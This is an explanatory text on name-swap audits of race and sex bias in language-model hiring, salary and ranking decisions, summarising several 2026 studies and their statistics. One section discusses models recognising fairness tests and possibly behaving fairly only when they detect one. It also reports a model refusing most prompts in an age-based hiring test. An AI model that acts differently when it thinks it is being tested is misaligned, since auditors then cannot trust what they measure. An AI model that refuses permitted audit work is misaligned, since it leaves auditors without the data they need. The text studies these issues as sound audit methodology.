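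Kline and colleagues varied the résumés within each pair, because an employer would probably have noticed two that matched except for the name. They drew each applicant's schools, past jobs and other details at random, independently of the name. A single pair is therefore weak evidence of the name's effect, but the other details balance out over thousands of applications, so the difference in contact rates estimates the average CDE of the name.

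On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between men's and women's contact rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. A woman's name raised the contact rate for applicants with White names and lowered it for those with Black names, by about 0.7 percentage points in each case.

### Fourteen language models

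With a language model, an auditor can submit exactly the same résumé twice in separate requests. Write d(n, z) for the model's decision, with 1 for a phone interview and 0 for a rejection, where n is the applicant's name and z is everything else in the request. For one résumé,

CDE = d(Black name, z) − d(White name, z).

This is the CDE of a name chosen because people associate it with a race, not the CDE of race itself. The rest of the request, z, includes the résumé, the job posting, the instructions to the model, and the required answer format.

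In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this design on 14 models. They took 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no". To test the effect of sex, they compared men's and women's names of the same race in 48,048 pairs, using 13 of the models.

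The table gives the effects in percentage points, with White names and men's names as the reference. The fourth column is the flip rate, calculated from the published counts. An asterisk marks effects that remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

| Model | Share advanced | Effect of a Black name | Decisions that changed with race | Effect of a woman's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
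| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | −2.12* | 5.8% | −1.92* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | +0.14 | 7.4% | −0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | +0.16 | 3.7% | +0.53* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | +0.16 | 11.7% | +0.68* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | +0.35 | 9.5% | +5.80* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | +0.37 | 8.1% | +0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | +0.40 | 6.9% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | +0.61* | 3.8% | +1.85* |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | +0.67* | 2.3% | +0.18 |
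| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | +0.70* | 4.1% | +0.41* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | +1.04* | 9.2% | +2.12* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | +1.04* | 5.6% | +0.63* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | +1.60* | 5.9% | +0.67* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | +3.01* | 15.2% | +0.84* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names or men's names. The later models either favoured Black names and women's names or showed no clear effect. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align the models first reversed the bias and then reduced it. OpenAI's models fit this pattern: the effect of a Black name went from −2.12 points in GPT-3.5-turbo to +0.61 in GPT-4o-mini and +0.14 in GPT-5.4-mini. But the audit includes only one model from 2023, so we can't tell from it whether other models of that generation favoured White names, and GLM-5.1, one of the newest models tested, had the second-largest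 effect in favour of Black names.

Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap exceeds the human one, which they give as 1.6 percentage points. Kline and colleagues' overall estimate of the human gap is 2.1 points, about the same as the model's. The human gap is larger in relative terms. Employers contacted Black-named applicants 92 per cent as often as White-named ones, while GPT-3.5-turbo, which advanced nearly everyone, advanced Black-named applicants about 98 per cent as often.

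Race had almost no average effect on GPT-oss-120b's decisions, but the decision changed in 11.7 per cent of pairs, about equally often in each direction. Race may help some applicants and harm others, as sex did in the shortlisting example. The model may also have responded to particular names, or given a different answer the second time, as the clinical models did in repeated runs. To separate these explanations, an auditor can swap one White name for another and see how often the decision changes. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri et al., 2025) includes such swaps within groups as a baseline.

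In the audit, GPT-oss-120b advanced 13 per cent of applicants in the race test and 45 per cent in the sex test, although both were meant to use the same prompt and the same kind of résumé. Something else must have differed between the two tests. This doesn't bias the comparison within a pair as long as both applicants were treated alike, but it makes this model's race and sex effects harder to compare.

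### What else a name signals

A name can also suggest an applicant's social class, age or family background. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people are more likely to perceive a name as Black if less educated Black mothers often choose it (DaShawn and Tanisha, for example) than if highly educated Black mothers do (Jalen and Nia). Researchers who pick the most recognisably Black names may therefore also pick names that suggest a poorer background.

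Language models can associate a name with social status as well as race. Morla and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, asked four models what they inferred from a set of names. All four identified the intended race every time. One model rated 93 per cent of the Black names as lower in status, while another rated none of them that way. For the first model, changing a White name to a Black name changes perceived status as well as perceived race. An auditor who wants the effect of race alone would need Black and White names with the same perceived status, which Morla and colleagues describe as a different experiment.

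First names also go in and out of fashion, so they give some indication of age. Kline and colleagues chose names that were common among people born between 1974 and 1979, but gave their applicants ages from 22 to 58. If both résumés state the age, as in Gao and colleagues' study, the model doesn't have to infer it from the name, though the name could still seem unusual for that age.

Within each combination of race and sex, Kline and colleagues found no significant differences between first names in how often employers contacted applicants, even though the names suggest different family backgrounds. This is some evidence that employers responded mainly to race, but with 19 first names in each group, the test could have missed moderate differences.

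Whether the model associated a name with race, with poverty or with both may matter less for a complaint about a particular screening tool. In each case, an applicant named Lakisha who would have got an interview as Emily has lost it because of her name. The distinction does matter for concluding that a model discriminates by race, and for predicting how it would treat a Black applicant named Emily.

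### Other ways to indicate race and sex

If a name were simply a stand-in for race, other signals of race should have the same effect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts to three models. The prompts asked for advice on health, salaries or the law, not for hiring decisions. To indicate that a user was Black, the study used a first name, an explicit statement, a question rewritten in African American Vernacular English, or an earlier conversation with a Black user.

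For each prompt, the researchers measured how much each signal changed the answer compared with no signal. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of signals' effects across the prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two signals changed the answers in the same pattern.

| Signals compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
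| Earlier conversations and other signals | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other signals | 0.49 |
| Black and White versions of the same signal | 0.98 |

In the last row, a Black name and a White name changed the answers in nearly the same pattern, so most of the change came from adding a name at all. The differences between groups were small and depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, the answers favoured Black users with at least one signal and White users with another. An audit using only one signal would have found a racial difference in the opposite direction from the majority of signals in 32 per cent of cases, and a difference between men and women in the opposite direction in 23 per cent. Results based on names seldom differed from the majority, while those based on dialect and earlier conversations often did.

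One reason is that the signals differ in strength. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, with "Unknown" as a possible answer, it identified Black users in 99 per cent of prompts that stated their race explicitly, but in only 9 to 36 per cent of prompts with a name, depending on the list of names. Morla and colleagues' models recognised race from names every time when asked about the names directly, so a model may be able to link a name to a race without doing so while answering another question. If an audit based on names finds no effect, the model may have inferred the applicant's race without using it, or may not have inferred it at all.

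The other reason is that a signal can change more than race. Rewriting a question in another dialect changes its grammar and vocabulary. OLMo2-7B never inferred that users of this dialect were Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models, so this can't be an effect of inferred race. In CDE terms, dialect changes both the variable under study and part of z, as the imperfect X-ray editor did when it faded the fluid.

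### How the wording of a posting changes the effect

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, stated the candidate's race or sex outright and varied the wording of the job posting. They asked six small models to rate, from 1 to 10, how well a job suited a candidate. For race, they wrote 20 pairs of postings with the same job title. One posting in each pair used inclusive language, such as a promise of equal opportunity, and the other used phrases like "seamless cultural fit", which can exclude people. For sex, they compared 20 postings with competitive language to 20 with cooperative language.

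| Wording of the posting | Reference group's score | Comparison group's score | CDE of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | White, 7.16 | Black, 8.45 | +1.29 |
| Exclusionary | White, 6.16 | Black, 6.25 | +0.09 |
| Cooperative | Men, 7.11 | Women, 7.53 | +0.42 |
| Competitive | Men, 6.85 | Women, 6.72 | −0.13 |

In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's study, exclusionary wording removed an advantage that non-White candidates had under inclusive postings, but it did not put them behind White candidates. Black candidates' scores fell by 2.20 points, compared with 1.00 for White candidates, but the CDE of race at the exclusionary wording was close to zero. Asian and Hispanic candidates also scored slightly higher than White ones at that wording. Kitahara and Yamaguchi nevertheless conclude that exclusionary language penalises non-White candidates.

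The result was different when the models played job seekers and rated their interest. Compared with the "White" label, the "Black" label raised interest by 0.37 points when the wording was inclusive and lowered it by 0.54 points when the wording was exclusionary. An employer who used such a model to recommend jobs might therefore show certain postings to fewer Black users, even if the screening model rated Black and White candidates equally.

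The results for sex are less certain. Women's scores differed significantly between the two kinds of posting and men's did not, but this doesn't show that the change for women differed from the change for men. The competitive postings were also for different jobs, such as regional director instead of patient care coordinator. When the models received only the job descriptions, without the titles, women's scores still changed more than men's (0.69 points compared with 0.28).

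### Rating, deciding and ranking

Martin Lukk found in an earlier study that models distributing charitable aid favoured Black applicants when rating requests one at a time, but ranked Asian applicants lower when comparing requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question had the same effect in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and fixed their main test before collecting the data.

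Each area had 12 base profiles and 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. The models scored each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked it in a group of four. In one version of the ranking task, the four applications were identical except for the name. In a disguised version, they also differed in quality. Each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position, so neither could explain a difference in average rank between races.

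The researchers planned 36 comparisons: four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants), three areas and three forms of question. With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. If no group had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the usual 5 per cent level would be 84 per cent. There are two common corrections for this:

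- The Bonferroni correction, which Gao and colleagues used, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5 per cent.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Vohra and Ravikiran used, limits the expected share of false findings among all the findings. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 2 × 0.05/36, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that meets its limit.

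None of the 36 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For example, Black names raised loan ratings by 0.045 points (95 per cent interval 0.016 to 0.074). The p-value of about 0.003 would be significant in a single test, but the correction's smallest threshold for 36 tests is 0.0014.

A result that fails a correction may still be a real effect, so Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether the effects were smaller than those in the study of charitable aid. In hiring, Black names had a 0.047-point advantage in ratings, and they could rule out an effect as large as the earlier study's 0.090 points. After adding 12,000 ranked applications, they could also rule out an effect on hiring ranks as large as the earlier 0.067 positions. They could not rule out an effect of that size on ranks in lending or triage.

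The effect of race did not differ detectably between rating and ranking, so the earlier reversal did not appear. The application listed first ranked 0.11 positions (0.094 standard deviations) higher on average. The largest effect of race or sex on ranks was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference could be due to chance, so listing order did not clearly matter more than race or sex.

Vohra and Ravikiran also describe a mistake in their audit. When they reworded the rating instructions, applicants with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with White names 3.43, which looked like a large effect of the wording. But the test's schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, which already had lower ratings under the original instructions. When they compared the same applications, the wording had no detectable effect on the racial difference.

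A name-swap audit has to keep the same question, answer scale, order of applicants and other applicants in the request when it changes the name. An employer whose software ranks candidates side by side needs to audit that ranking. Results from rating candidates one at a time may also apply to the ranking, but the employer would have to check.

### When a model recognises the test

Four applications that differ only in the name look like a test, which may affect how a model ranks them. When asked to say in their own words what such a request was for, Vohra and Ravikiran's models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. They also gave all four applicants the same rank every time. The models may treat the groups equally in ordinary use, or only when they detect a test. The ties may also simply be the correct answer, since the request allowed them and the models also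 tied every set of applications that differed only in a detail such as a hobby.

The models identified fairness tests much less often when the tests were disguised. They described only 2 per cent of the disguised rankings as fairness tests, and none of the applications they were given one at a time. But when the researchers offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five choices, the models picked it for 70 per cent of the disguised rankings and for 74 per cent of similar rankings in which race didn't vary. So the multiple-choice question probably suggested the answer.

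Gao and colleagues presented one applicant at a time, so their models could not compare the two résumés in a pair and were less likely to recognize the test, though a model might still detect an artificial profile. Explicit labels carry a greater risk, because developers train models to respond carefully to statements about race and sex. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 83 per cent of the time in a hiring test about age, but only 8 per cent in one about social class. A refusal leaves the auditor with no decision to compare, and dropping refusals would restrict the CDE to cases in which the model made a choice.

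### Why the audits disagree

Qwen3.5-397B appears in both of the large 2026 hiring audits. Gao and colleagues found that Black names raised its callback rate by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran found an average effect of −0.2 points on yes-or-no decisions across their five models, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the second is an average and Qwen could differ from the other four models. The audits also used different names, résumés and prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 hiring profiles.

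The contrast between outcomes is clearer for GPT-4o-mini, which advanced women more often than men by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), the same model estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions. All five models in that study gave men higher salaries, by 1 to 3 per cent. A model could thus favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when suggesting salaries.

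But Keita and colleagues changed more than the name. The male versions used words like "technical lead" and the female ones "people manager", and a recruiter might reasonably pay those roles differently. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they kept these descriptions the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three models then gave the male version a significantly higher salary when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, and one did when it described a senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

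More realistic prompts can also produce larger effects. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context led to differences of up to 12 points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates. Most of the effects with Gao and colleagues' short prompt were below 2 points.

The evidence suggests that changing only the name on a résumé has a small average effect on recent models' outputs, and that in interview decisions this effect more often favours Black and female applicants than the reverse. Several models showed no clear effect, and the pattern does not hold for every task, as the salary estimates show.

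### How many names and prompts an audit needs

The number of pairs an audit needs depends on the flip rate. If F is the flip rate, D the average effect and n the number of independent pairs, the 95 per cent interval extends on either side of the estimate by about

1.96 × √((F − D²) / n).

For GPT-3.5-turbo, with F = 0.058, D = −0.021 and n = 24,024, this gives a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points, which agrees with the interval Gao and colleagues report. An auditor would need about 9,000 pairs to measure the same effect to within half a point. A few hundred pairs are enough to detect an effect of 10 points, but not one of 1 point.

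Submitting more résumés can't make up for using too few names. Suppose the effect of a name on the callback rate varies within each group with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With three names per group, the choice of names alone adds an uncertainty of about ±1.6 points to the difference between two groups, however many résumés the auditor submits. With 50 names per group, it adds about ±0.4 points. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how models assess start-up founders, used three names for each combination of sex and origin, and lists this small number as a limitation for comparing origins.

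In practice, the effects of individual names may vary less than that. Leaving out any one of Vohra and Ravikiran's names changed none of their main estimates by more than 0.02 standard deviations, and Tonneau and colleagues' three lists had nearly identical effects though they shared few names. An auditor can't know this in advance, so it is sensible to start with several dozen names per group and check how much the results vary from name to name.

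The same reasoning applies to prompts. An and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, used 820 prompt templates, but these combined only five basic wordings with 41 occupations and four levels of qualification. Gao and colleagues used a single prompt, so their intervals don't reflect how the effects might change with a different one. Auditors who want to describe a model in general need many wordings. If an employer always uses the same prompt, the audit needs only that prompt, but it has to be repeated when the employer changes the prompt or the provider updates the model.
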